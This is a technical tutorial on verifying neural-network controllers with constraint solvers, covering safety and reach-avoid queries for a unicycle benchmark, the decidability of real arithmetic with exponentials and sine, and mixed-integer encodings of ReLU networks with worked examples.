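# Verifying neural-network-controlled systems with mixed-integer and nonlinear constraint solvers

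## The control loop, the safety question and the solvers

In a neural feedback system, a neural network repeatedly reads a physical system's state or sensors and chooses its next action. Engineers have built racing drones, cars and collision-avoidance advisers for pilots this way. Verifying such a system means proving a claim about every possible run, for instance that a car never leaves the road. Testing cannot do this because each test covers one starting point and one history of disturbances, and there are infinitely many of both. One way to cover them all is to write the physics, the network and the claim as equations and inequalities and give these to a constraint solver. This is a program that searches for values satisfying every constraint and can sometimes prove that none exist. How well this works depends largely on which functions appear in the equations. Some solvers accept only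 linear constraints, others accept polynomials, and a few accept sines and exponentials.

### The loop as a formula

The physical part of the loop is the plant: a car, a pendulum, an aircraft. Its state is a list of numbers such as position and speed. A sensor measures the state, the network turns the measurement into an action, and the action changes how the plant moves until the next measurement. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one turn of the loop as

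s′ = s + (F(s) + B·u(s) + ε) · Δt

where s is the present state and s′ the next one. F(s) is the rate at which the state would change without any control. The network's output is u(s), and the matrix B routes each output to the state variables it acts on. The disturbance ε (a gust, a slipping tyre) can take any value in a fixed set E, and Δt is the length of the time step. Because ε is free within E, a single state has a whole set of possible successors, and a proof has to cover all of them.

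The formula idealises the plant: it assumes a perfect sensor, since the network reads s itself, and it changes the state in discrete steps, while real plants move continuously. ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify such loops, defines its benchmarks by differential equations. For the discrete versions, the organisers use forward Euler integration, which holds the rate of change constant for the whole step (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). A proof about the discrete formula therefore does not hold for the continuous plant unless someone bounds the Euler error and adds it to E.

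### The unicycle car

The running example is an ARCH benchmark that models a car as a "unicycle", a point in the plane with position (x, y), speed v, and a steering angle θ that is also its direction of travel. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) uses a discrete version with 50 time steps of 0.2 seconds, or 10 seconds in all.

| State variable | Next value | Start | Goal |
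|---|---|---|---|
| x | x + 0.2 · v · cos θ | 9.5 to 9.55 | −0.6 to 0.6 |
| y | y + 0.2 · v · sin θ | −4.5 to −4.45 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| θ | θ + 0.2 · (steering action) | 2.1 to 2.11 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| v | v + 0.2 · (speed action + w) | 1.5 to 1.51 | −0.3 to 0.3 |

The disturbance w lies between −0.0001 and 0.0001. The network has one hidden layer of 500 neurons with the ReLU activation, which outputs max(z, 0) for an input z. It was trained to imitate a model predictive controller, a conventional controller that plans ahead by optimisation. In the competition's version, ordinary code subtracts 20 from each network output to get the action, and a proof has to include this subtraction too.

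The car starts about 10.5 units from the origin, pointing about 120 degrees from the x-axis. Within ten seconds it must be close to the origin, nearly at rest and pointing along the x-axis. If it starts at the corner of the starting box where x = 9.5, y = −4.5, θ = 2.1 and v = 1.5, then cos θ is about −0.505 and sin θ about 0.863, so after one step the car is at roughly x = 9.35, y = −4.24. The network's first action changes θ and v, so it affects the car's position only from the second step on.

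### Safety, reach-avoid and the time horizon

To turn the loop into a question one has to fix a set I of starting states, a number of steps T, a set G of goal states and, for each step t, a set A(t) of unsafe states. Letting A depend on t makes room for moving obstacles. There are then two conditions:

- *Avoid:* for every start in I, every sequence of disturbances from E and every t from 0 to T, the state at step t lies outside A(t).
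- *Reach:* for every start in I there is a step t, at most T, at which the state lies in G whatever the disturbances were.

Safety in the narrow sense is the avoid condition, which requires that no trajectory enters the unsafe set. A reach-avoid specification requires both the reach and avoid conditions. The reach condition allows the system to leave G after entering it. For the unicycle, the unsafe set is empty, so the benchmark is a pure reach task. Turning it into a safety question requires adding an obstacle.

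Both conditions apply only up to step T, so a proof for the unicycle covers only the first ten seconds. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a stronger guarantee, one with no time limit, using the example of a car on a straight road in a crosswind. If the wind shifts by no more than 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25, the car never leaves the road. Daggitt and colleagues note that automatic tools that compute reachable states usually give guarantees only for bounded horizons, and that the tools' performance degrades quickly as the horizon grows.

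*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) compares three approaches. Sampling runs finitely many scenarios and looks for failures. It scales well and industry relies on it, but it cannot prove that there are none. Reachability analysis computes the reachable set, which is all the states the system can be in after a given number of steps, but greater precision makes it harder to scale. Invariance analysis looks for a certificate, such as a function whose values separate the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. It can hold for all time but is often hard to construct.

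### From a claim to a query

The avoid condition begins with "for every", and solvers are better at "is there". So one negates the claim and searches for a violation. The resulting formula, the query, has these constraints:

- s₀ lies in I;
- for each t from 0 to T − 1, sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + (F(sₜ) + B·u(sₜ) + εₜ) · Δt, with εₜ in E;
- sₜ lies in A(t) for at least one t from 0 to T.

If no values satisfy the constraints, no violation exists and the system is safe for T steps. VNN-COMP, the competition for verifying networks on their own, follows the same convention. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) write in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that its specifications define counterexamples, so a tool proves a property by showing that the specification is unsatisfiable.

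The crosswind car example has a small query. The network takes the current sensor reading p and the previous one q and returns a change of velocity u(p, q). Daggitt and colleagues' proof for all time needs one fact about the network: whenever p and q both lie between −3.25 and 3.25, the absolute value of u(p, q) + 2p − q is below 1.25. The query keeps the two ranges but negates the conclusion, requiring the absolute value to be at least 1.25. It calls the network once and leaves out the physics, which a separate proof by induction covers.

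For the unicycle, one can pick a step t and search for a start and disturbances that put the car outside the goal box at that step. The car is outside if any of eight alternatives holds, such as x above 0.6, x below −0.6 or y above 0.2. If none exist, every trajectory is in the goal at step t and the reach condition holds. Finding a solution would not refute the condition, because the car might reach the goal at another step. Refuting it requires a start from which the car can miss the goal at every step up to 50.

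A query written out in full for 50 steps contains 50 copies of the network. Akinwande and colleagues instead go one step at a time, minimising and maximising each state variable separately and using the resulting box as the starting set for the next step. With four variables, this takes eight optimisation problems per step and 400 for the whole run. Each problem is small, but the boxes don't capture how the variables depend on one another, and they tend to grow. According to Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, the basic difference from checking a network alone is that the network's outputs influence its next inputs, so any looseness in the bounds compounds over time. Putting several steps into one problem keeps more of the dependence between variables but makes the problem harder to solve.

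### What the answers mean

A solver returns one of three answers. "Unsatisfiable" means no violation exists. "Satisfiable" means the solver found a violation, and it usually returns the starting state and list of disturbances that produce it, which anyone can replay in a simulator. "Unknown" means the solver stopped or ran out of time before determining whether a violation exists.

The first two answers differ in the evidence they provide, because "unsatisfiable" comes with no counterexample to replay. Some SMT solvers (a family described below) can produce a proof instead, which an independent program can check, according to cvc5's *SMT Solver Outputs*. VNN-COMP's rules reflect this difference. When tools disagree, the judges accept a reported violation only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, an "unknown" earns nothing and a wrong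 answer loses 150.

These readings hold if the query describes the system exactly. Often it cannot, so the engineer replaces a difficult function with a band that is guaranteed to contain it. The approximate system then has every behaviour of the real one and some extra ones. An "unsatisfiable" result still applies to the real system, but a "satisfiable" result may not, because the violation might use one of the extra behaviours. Such a violation is called a spurious counterexample.

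A verification method is *sound* if it never reports "safe" for an unsafe system. It is *complete* if it always terminates with the right answer on the class of queries it accepts. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless, so completeness matters too. Methods that approximate are usually incomplete. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining networks' decisions, describes a "don't know" state in which the property is true but the bounds are too loose to prove it. A class of formulas is *decidable* if some algorithm terminates with the right answer on every formula in it. A sound and complete solver exists in principle for every decidable class and for no undecidable one, though it may take too long to be practical.

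A verifier's soundness also holds only for the mathematical model it checks. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that solvers often treat networks as functions on exact real numbers, while networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses the difference between the full-precision network and the deployed one to mislead every sound verifier its authors knew of.

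### What each kind of solver accepts

**Linear programming** minimises or maximises a linear expression over real variables, subject to linear equations and inequalities that must all hold. It can express linear plant dynamics and boxes such as the car's starting set, but it cannot express "or" between constraints.

**Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP)** extends linear programming with variables restricted to whole numbers. A variable that can only be 0 or 1 can select between two linear pieces, so MILP can express "or" conditions and, on bounded regions, continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces, including ReLU networks.

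**SMT solvers** (satisfiability modulo theories) combine a search over true/false choices with a procedure for some kind of arithmetic. They accept constraints combined with "and", "or" and "not" in any arrangement. Many handle linear constraints, and some also handle polynomials. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) mentions iSAT3, which can handle exponentials and cosines.

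**Global nonlinear solvers** look for the lowest value of a nonlinear function on a bounded region and a bound showing that no point has a lower value. Most use branch and bound, which starts with a quickly computed lower bound and, where that is inconclusive, splits the region and bounds each part again. The network verifier α,β-CROWN uses a similar method. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how it proves that a function is positive on a box. The verifier passes linear bounds through the function operation by operation (bound propagation) and checks whether the resulting lower bound is positive. If it is not, the verifier splits the box, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of the pieces at once. The function may contain network layers, products and sines.

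The unicycle fits none of the linear formats as it stands. MILP can represent the kink in each of the network's ReLUs exactly, but it has no exact form for the sine and cosine, which are transcendental functions, meaning that no polynomial equation defines them. The product v · cos θ is also nonlinear, and replacing cos θ with a new variable c that has linear bounds would still leave v · c, a product of two unknowns. Over 50 steps, the full query contains 25,000 ReLUs, 100 sines and cosines, and 100 products, each depending on earlier results.

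So far we have assumed that the network receives x, y, θ and v directly. If the car uses a camera instead, u(s) becomes u(c(s)), where c maps the state of the world to an image. The network is still a known function, but nobody has an exact formula for c, which depends on light, weather and the look of the road. There may be no formula for the specification either. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of a classifier of animal pictures. Calling it correct in a mathematical sense would require a formal definition of when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who could write one would probably not need the network.

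## Which kinds of arithmetic can be decided

When a network takes the state directly as input, every function in the query has a formula. Whether one algorithm can decide every query of a given form then depends on the operations in those formulas, and adding a single function can change whether such an algorithm exists. The table starts with the least expressive arithmetic over the real numbers, and each later row includes the operations of the rows above it.

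| Operation added | Sample condition | Decidable? | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, multiplication by constants, comparison | u + 2p − q ≥ 1.25 | Yes | NP-complete for queries |
| Multiplication of unknowns | x² + y² < 1 | Yes | Doubly exponential with the standard method |
| Exponential | y · (1 + eˣ) = eˣ | Open; yes if Schanuel's conjecture holds | Unknown |
| Sine on a bounded interval | x′ = x + 0.2 · v · cos θ, with θ between −10 and 10 | Yes if Schanuel's conjecture holds | Unknown |
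| Sine on the whole line | sin(πx) = 0 | No | None, since no algorithm exists |

The table describes whole classes of formulas. A solver may well solve a particular query from an undecidable class, but no solver can solve every query in that class.

### Linear arithmetic and ReLU networks

The query for the car in a crosswind is linear apart from the network. If the network uses ReLUs, it fits into linear arithmetic too. A ReLU with input z and output y is the formula

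(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z),

as Bollig shows, and the rest of the network consists of additions and multiplications by fixed weights.

This suggests an algorithm that tries every way of choosing one of the two alternatives for each ReLU. Each combination gives a list of linear inequalities, and linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether they have a common solution. The system is safe if no combination has a solution. However, a single call of the unicycle's network has 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations. In *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2024) uses the same idea to show that finding a violation is a problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Wurm's certificate is the list of chosen alternatives. The violating input could serve as the certificate only with a proof that it has a short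 description.

The problem is also NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP. The proof Bollig presents turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. In 3SAT, one has to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause, such as "X₁ or X₂ or X₃", is true. If true is written as 1 and false as 0, then 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) is 0 when all three variables are false and 1 otherwise. The sum of k such terms is k exactly when all k clauses are true. Because the network's inputs are real numbers, the query also has to exclude values such as 0.5. It does this by requiring an extra output for each variable, ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5, to be zero, which happens only at x = 0 and x = 1.

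Making the network simpler doesn't make reachability much easier to decide. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired flaws in both halves of the original proof and identified the number of ReLUs as the source of the hardness. According to *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), the problem is already NP-hard when every weight and bias is 0, a fixed positive value or a fixed negative value. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, show that layers of four neurons are enough to make it hard. Wurm shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the network has only linear layers. The hardness results are all worst-case and rely on networks that encode logic problems, which controllers are not trained to do.

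By contrast, no short certificate is known in general for the absence of violations. Problems of this kind belong to the class co-NP. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) lists several common checks as co-NP-complete, including whether all inputs in a given region lead to permitted outputs and whether two networks compute the same function.

Linear arithmetic stays decidable even when a formula freely mixes "for every" and "there is". Bollig proves this by writing each real number as an infinite string of binary digits and building automata that check sums digit by digit.

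### Why the number of steps matters

So far the number of steps has been fixed. If the plant is also piecewise linear, 50 steps of the loop are equivalent to one deep ReLU network, so the query stays in NP. Bournez and colleagues study what happens when the number of steps is unlimited. They repeatedly apply a ReLU network of width four to its own output and ask whether any starting point in one box ever reaches another box.

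- With a limit of T steps, the problem is NP-complete if one measures the cost against T itself.
- If one measures the cost against the number of digits in T, so that a million steps count as only seven symbols, the problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the counterpart of NP in which certificates and checking time may be exponentially long.
- With no limit on the steps, it is undecidable.

Bournez and colleagues prove the undecidable case by building a network that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. They store each half of the machine's tape as a single number whose base-4 digits are all 1 or 3. Leaving out 0 and 2 keeps the codes for different symbols a fixed distance apart. Without that gap, a ReLU network could not read the leading digit, because it is a continuous function. A fixed number of applications of the network carries out one step of the machine,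 and the target box corresponds to the machine halting. Most points in the starting box are not valid codes, so the network also keeps a fourth number that permanently marks any run in which it reads an invalid digit. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine halts, so none can decide this reachability problem.

*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) had already found the problem undecidable with a trivial plant, whole-number weights and a single starting state. So no general algorithm can decide safety without a time limit, even when every step is piecewise linear. Proofs are still possible for particular systems, such as the induction for the crosswind car.

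### Polynomials

Suppose the unicycle must avoid a round obstacle of radius 1 centered at the origin. The unsafe set is x² + y² < 1, which is nonlinear because it multiplies unknowns. A square obstacle would need only linear constraints. Wurm notes the same difference in robustness questions, where the largest-coordinate and sum-of-coordinates distances give linear constraints but the Euclidean distance does not.

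Alfred Tarski proved around the middle of the last century that polynomial arithmetic over the real numbers is decidable. His algorithm determines whether any statement built from polynomial equations and inequalities with "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is" is true. No algorithm can do this for all such statements about whole numbers. It follows that no formula of real polynomial arithmetic can single out the whole numbers, since Tarski's algorithm could then decide statements about them too.

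According to Bollig, the running time of Tarski's own algorithm was non-elementary, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds it. Later methods reduced this to doubly exponential time. The best known is cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which George Collins published in 1975. It divides space into finitely many cells. Every polynomial in the formula has a constant sign within each cell, so the algorithm only has to test one point per cell.

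The obstacle gives a small example, with the single polynomial x² + y² − 1. The algorithm first eliminates y by finding the values of x at which the number of solutions for y changes. These values, −1 and 1, divide the x-axis into two points and three intervals. For each of these five pieces, the algorithm takes a sample value of x, solves for y and cuts the vertical line at the solutions. To the left of −1 there are no solutions, so the line stays whole. At −1 there is one solution, which gives three pieces, and between −1 and 1 there are two, which gives five. The right side mirrors the left, so there are 13 cells in total. Only one of them lies inside the obstacle, and its sample point is (0, 0). The cells can also be used to answer questions with quantifiers. For instance, there is a y that puts (x, y) inside the obstacle exactly when x lies strictly between −1 and 1.

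The eliminations make the algorithm slow. To remove a variable, it compares the polynomials in pairs, so their number can roughly square each time, and their degrees grow similarly. If the number did square, ten polynomials would become 100, then 10,000, then 100 million after three eliminations. Squaring once per variable makes the total doubly exponential in the number of variables.

A verification query uses only "there is" quantifiers, which makes it easier to decide in theory. The problems that reduce to such queries over polynomials form the class ∃ℝ. This class contains NP, and John Canny showed in 1988 that its problems can be solved in polynomial memory, and therefore in single rather than double exponential time. Bournez and colleagues report Wurm's result that exact verification is ∃ℝ-complete for any activation that is a nonlinear polynomial, such as x².

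### The exponential function

The sigmoid activation, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), uses the exponential function. Tarski's exponential function problem is whether polynomial arithmetic remains decidable when eˣ is added. The problem has been open since the 1950s, according to *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023), and Bollig's 2026 notes still give its status as unknown.

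The difficulty is deciding whether an expression built from polynomials and exponentials is exactly zero, which a decision algorithm eventually has to do. Computing more digits can show that the value isn't zero, but if every digit is zero, the computation never ends. For polynomial expressions, there are formulas for how close to zero a nonzero value can be, so the algorithm can stop once it has computed enough digits to rule out a nonzero value. No such bound is known for expressions with exponentials.

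Schanuel's conjecture would fill this gap. It concerns n complex numbers z₁, …, zₙ that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that no sum of rational multiples of them is zero unless all the multiples are. The conjecture is that at least n of the 2n numbers z₁, …, zₙ, e^z₁, …, e^zₙ are then algebraically independent, meaning that no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients vanishes on them. For example, 1 and iπ have exponentials e and −1. Since 1 and −1 are rational, the two independent numbers would have to be iπ and e, so no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients could vanish on π and e. In effect, the conjecture rules out algebraic relations among exponentials beyond those that follow from the familiar laws of algebra.

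Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that Schanuel's conjecture implies a positive answer to Tarski's problem. They also showed that decidability is equivalent to a weaker statement, essentially that one can compute the missing bound on how close to zero a nonzero value can be. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) applies the result to networks by writing every sigmoid neuron as an equation with exponentials. If the conjecture holds, verification is therefore decidable for sigmoid networks of any depth.

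### Sine, with and without bounds

The sine function on the whole line destroys decidability because it brings the whole numbers back: sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number. Even the constant π can come from the formula itself, as the only number p between 3 and 4 with sin p = 0. This makes it possible to write any Diophantine equation, a polynomial equation for which one wants whole-number solutions. Take a³ + b³ + c³ = 42. As a query over the reals it is

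Real arithmetic with the sine function is undecidable, because it can express any polynomial equation over the integers, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary equation of that kind has a solution. For example, consider the constraints 3 < p < 4, sin p = 0, sin(pa) = 0, sin(pb) = 0, sin(pc) = 0, a³ + b³ + c³ = 42. The first two force p to equal π, and the next three then force a, b and c to be integers, so solving the constraints means finding three integers whose cubes sum to 42.

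This query is satisfiable exactly when 42 is the sum of the cubes of three integers. Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found the first solution only in 2019, and its three numbers have 17 digits each. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970, completing work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no algorithm can decide for every Diophantine equation whether it has a solution. An algorithm that could decide every query with polynomials and sine could also decide this, so no such algorithm exists. Limiting it to verification queries doesn't help, because the query above, like them, uses no "for every".

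*Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) cites a related theorem, proved by Daniel Richardson in 1968, as a reason to doubt that problems with sigmoids belong to ∃ℝ. But the theorem depends on a function that oscillates forever, and the sigmoid only rises. Wilkie showed that every set of real numbers definable by a formula with polynomials and the exponential is a finite union of points and intervals, a property called o-minimality. The whole numbers are not such a union, so formulas of this kind cannot define them, and the argument with sine has no counterpart for the exponential.

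Confining sine to a bounded interval has the same effect. Between −10 and 10, the condition sin(πx) = 0 picks out only 21 whole numbers, while the proof of undecidability needs all of them. Lou van den Dries observed in the 1980s that the real numbers with sine on a bounded interval are o-minimal, so no formula can define the whole numbers there either. This blocks the proof but does not supply an algorithm, since the problem of recognising zero remains. The known decidability result again depends on Schanuel's conjecture. If the conjecture is true, an extension of Macintyre and Wilkie's method shows that the real numbers with the exponential and bounded sine and cosine are decidable.

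The unicycle benchmark is a bounded case. Its starting states lie in a box, and a ReLU network's output is bounded when its inputs are, so one can compute bounds on θ that hold for all 50 steps. The undecidability of real arithmetic with unrestricted sine therefore does not apply to this benchmark, although the guarantee that an exact algorithm finishes would still depend on an unproved conjecture.

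### From networks to the exponential and back

If Schanuel's conjecture is true, verifying sigmoid networks is decidable. Isac and colleagues prove that verifying networks with sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and NLReLU (ln(max(x, 0) + 1)) activations is decidable if and only if exponential arithmetic is. Decidability is therefore no easier to establish for these networks than for exponential arithmetic in general, even though a network multiplies only by fixed weights.

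To get from networks to exponential arithmetic, one rewrites each activation. A sigmoid with input x and output y becomes

(eˣ + 1) · y = eˣ,

and tanh becomes (eˣ + e⁻ˣ) · y = eˣ − e⁻ˣ. For NLReLU one writes z for the ReLU of x and adds eʸ = z + 1. An algorithm for exponential arithmetic would therefore settle every such network query.

Getting back is harder, because multiplication and the exponential have to come out of activations and linear constraints alone. The proof starts with the logarithm. For x of at least 1, ln x is simply NLReLU(x − 1). For x between 0 and 1 it uses the activations in reverse, since a query may ask for a number a with σ(a) = x. The inverses are

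σ⁻¹(x) = ln x − ln(1 − x) and 2 · tanh⁻¹(x) = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x).

Subtracting the second from the first gives ln x − ln(1 + x). Adding NLReLU(x) = ln(1 + x) then gives ln x. At x = 0.5, the three terms are 0, −1.0986 and 0.4055, which add up to ln 0.5 = −0.6931.

Arithmetic with addition and the logarithm can also express multiplication. For positive a and b, the constraint c = a · b is equivalent to ln c = ln a + ln b, and case distinctions cover zero and negative numbers.

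Tarski's problem includes formulas with "for every" as well as "there is". A verification query can use only "there is", so rewriting y = eˣ as x = ln y doesn't turn every formula into a query. Every formula with the exponential has an equivalent that uses only "there is", but Isac and colleagues know of no general method for finding it. They therefore use the function e(x) = exp(1/(1 + x²)). Macintyre and Wilkie had shown how to find the equivalent formula for this function, and that deciding arithmetic with e(x) is enough to decide arithmetic with the full exponential. Writing y = e(x) takes only one logarithm and two multiplications.

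The converse, from network verification back to exponential arithmetic, depends on NLReLU, an activation function that few networks use. For the usual sigmoid and tanh networks, the theorem therefore shows only that verification is decidable if exponential arithmetic is. Someone might still find an algorithm for verifying these networks without solving Tarski's problem. Isac and colleagues name removing the need for NLReLU as a goal for future work.

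For training, by contrast, *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (2023) proves without NLReLU that deciding the problem for sigmoid networks is equivalent to deciding exponential arithmetic with only existential quantifiers. NLReLU is likely unnecessary because the weights are unknowns during training, so a weight times a neuron's output is already a product of unknowns. ReLU networks show a similar gap, since training is ∃ℝ-complete and verification is only NP-complete.

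### One hidden sigmoid layer

For networks with a single hidden layer, Ivanov and colleagues get by without Schanuel's conjecture. They replace the inputs by exponentials of the inputs. Suppose a neuron computes σ(3y/2 + b) from an input y. Its output h satisfies

h · (1 + e^(−3y/2) · e^(−b)) = 1.

Substituting z = e^(−y/2) turns this into the polynomial equation h · (1 + z³ · e^(−b)) = 1. A neuron with weight 5/2 would contain z⁵, so all neurons in the layer can share one new variable per input. A negative weight gives a negative power of z, which the proof replaces with a power of a second variable w, where z · w = 1. An input range from α to β becomes a range for z from e^(−β/2) to e^(−α/2). Tarski's algorithm can then decide the resulting polynomial problem.

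The theorem requires the constants in the new formula, such as e^b and the limits on z, to be rational numbers. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that e raised to any nonzero rational power is transcendental, meaning that it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients, and therefore irrational. Computers store biases as rational numbers, so a stored network with nonzero biases never meets the condition. Ivanov and colleagues call the assumption mild because arbitrarily small changes to the parameters can satisfy it.

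Lindemann's theorem also offers a way to decide the query without changing the network. If all weights, biases and input limits are rational, every constant in the formula is a power of one number t = e^(1/k), for some whole number k. Tarski's method then reduces the query to the signs of polynomials with integer coefficients at t. Because t is transcendental, such a polynomial is zero at t only if all its coefficients are zero. Otherwise, computing enough digits reveals the sign.

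The substitution fails for a second hidden layer because the outputs h then appear in an exponent. The same happens at a second step of the control loop, because the network's first action changes its next input. The theorem therefore covers queries that call the network once, such as the crosswind car query, but not a loop written out over several steps.

### Activation functions compared

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) classifies networks by the functions that make up their activations. The widest class contains networks with piecewise Noetherian activations. A family of smooth functions is Noetherian if the derivative of each member is a polynomial in the variables and the members of the family. The sigmoid qualifies because σ′ = σ · (1 − σ). The table combines this classification with the complexity results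 for linear input and output conditions.

| Pieces of the activation | Example | Decidable? | Complexity of exact verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noetherian | Sigmoid | Not marked as decidable by Teuber and colleagues | ∃ℝ-hard for the exponential, ELU, Gaussian and arctangent (Wurm's result, in Bournez and colleagues) |
| Polynomial | x² | Yes | ∃ℝ-complete for x² |
| Linear | Max pooling | Yes | NP-complete |
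| ReLU | max(x, 0) | Yes | NP-complete |

The Noetherian class as a whole is undecidable, though the case of sigmoid networks alone remains open. The class includes sine and cosine, since each is the other's derivative up to sign, and a network with sine activations and polynomial conditions can express Diophantine equations. Teuber and colleagues also permit polynomial conditions on inputs and outputs, which make the query polynomial rather than linear even for a ReLU network.

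Later work has added lower bounds, but the central question remains open. In November 2026, Bournez and colleagues wrote that the decidability of exact verification with functions like tanh still depended on contested hypotheses. They also proved that the problem becomes NP-complete for all the common smooth activations if the answer may be wrong within a small tolerance.

Replacing real numbers with numbers of a fixed bit width also restores decidability. A network with a fixed number of inputs then has only finitely many possible inputs, and a computer could in principle try them all. Graph networks accept graphs of any size, so they have infinitely many possible inputs even at fixed bit width. Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, prove that verification is still decidable for a common kind of graph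 network at fixed bit width, whatever the activation function. The problem is NEXPTIME-complete, or coNEXPTIME-complete for claims about all graphs. It becomes NP-complete when the search is limited to counterexamples with a bounded number of nodes.

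## Encoding the network exactly

Practical solvers avoid trying all 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations of cases for the unicycle's ReLUs by leaving most cases undecided and often ruling out many combinations at once. To do this, they need an encoding of each ReLU that covers both of its cases.

### One ReLU as four inequalities

Let y = max(x, 0), where x is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u. The output is at least x and at least 0, which gives two linear constraints. It also equals one of the two, so either y ≤ x or y ≤ 0. To express this "or", Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, add a variable z that is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off:

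y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ x − l(1 − z), y ≤ u·z, z ∈ {0, 1}.

If z = 1, the third constraint becomes y ≤ x, so y = x. The fourth becomes y ≤ u, which excludes nothing because x is at most u. If z = 0, the fourth becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0. The third becomes y ≤ x − l, which excludes nothing because x − l is never negative. The common name "big-M encoding" comes from versions that use one large constant M in place of both −l and u.

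With l = −2 and u = 3, the last two inequalities are y ≤ x + 2(1 − z) and y ≤ 3z:

| Input | z = 1 (on) | z = 0 (off) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | y ≥ 1 and y ≤ 1 | y ≥ 1 and y ≤ 0, impossible | 1 |
| x = −1 | y ≥ 0 and y ≤ −1, impossible | y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0 | 0 |

At x = 0, z can take either value, and both give y = 0. The encoding is exact, so it adds no behaviour that the network lacks. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande et al.) uses it for the unicycle, where each call of the network needs at most 500 binary variables like z.

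### Why tight bounds matter

A MILP solver begins by letting z take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. In the example, y can then be as high as 3(x + 2)/5, the straight line from (−2, 0) to (3, 3). At x = −1 the relaxed neuron can output anything from 0 to 0.6, although the real one outputs 0. With looser bounds of −20 and 30, the relaxed neuron could output up to 11.4 at the same input.

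If the relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the exact one, and the solver can stop. Otherwise it picks a z with a fractional value, solves the problem once with z = 0 and once with z = 1, and continues in the same way. Loose bounds weaken the relaxation, so the solver has to search more branches.

Tight bounds can also remove z. If u is at most 0, the neuron is always off and y = 0. If l is at least 0, it is always on and y = x. Tjeng and colleagues call such neurons stable. To find them, they first use interval arithmetic, which computes l by adding up each input's smallest possible contribution and u by adding up each input's largest. They solve linear programs for tighter bounds only if these bounds don't settle the sign of x.

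They tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits, checking whether small changes to the pixels could alter its answer. Each image took 3.5 seconds on average, and at least half of the images needed no branching. When they computed the bounds over all possible images rather than only those near the given one, the average time rose to 58 seconds and the number of search nodes rose from about 2 to 650. The method worked on networks with over 100,000 ReLUs, most of which were presumably stable.

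In a control loop, boxes that grow from step to step make verification slower as well as less precise, because a wider box leaves more neurons unstable.

### A small network worked through

Bollig gives a network with three ReLUs that computes the maximum of two numbers:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(−x₂), y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃.

Suppose y is a speed command, x₁ lies between 0 and 2, and x₂ lies between 1 and 2. The safety claim is that y stays below 2.5, so the solver searches for inputs in these ranges that give y ≥ 2.5. The claim is true because neither input exceeds 2, but the solver has to prove it from the weights.

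Interval arithmetic settles two of the neurons. The input of h₂ is always positive, so h₂ = x₂, and the input of h₃ is always negative, so h₃ = 0. The input of h₁ ranges from −2 to 1, so this neuron needs a z. That leaves y = h₁ + x₂ with

h₁ ≥ x₁ − x₂, h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 2(1 − z), h₁ ≤ z.

Intervals alone give y ≤ 3. The relaxed linear program gives a tighter bound of 8/3 (about 2.67), at x₁ = x₂ = 2 with z = 2/3 and h₁ = 2/3. This is still above 2.5, so the solver has to branch on z. Setting z = 0 gives h₁ = 0 and y = x₂, while setting z = 1 gives y = x₁. In both branches y is at most 2, so the query is unsatisfiable and the claim holds. The solver needed three linear programs, whereas trying every combination would have taken eight.

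### The SMT alternative

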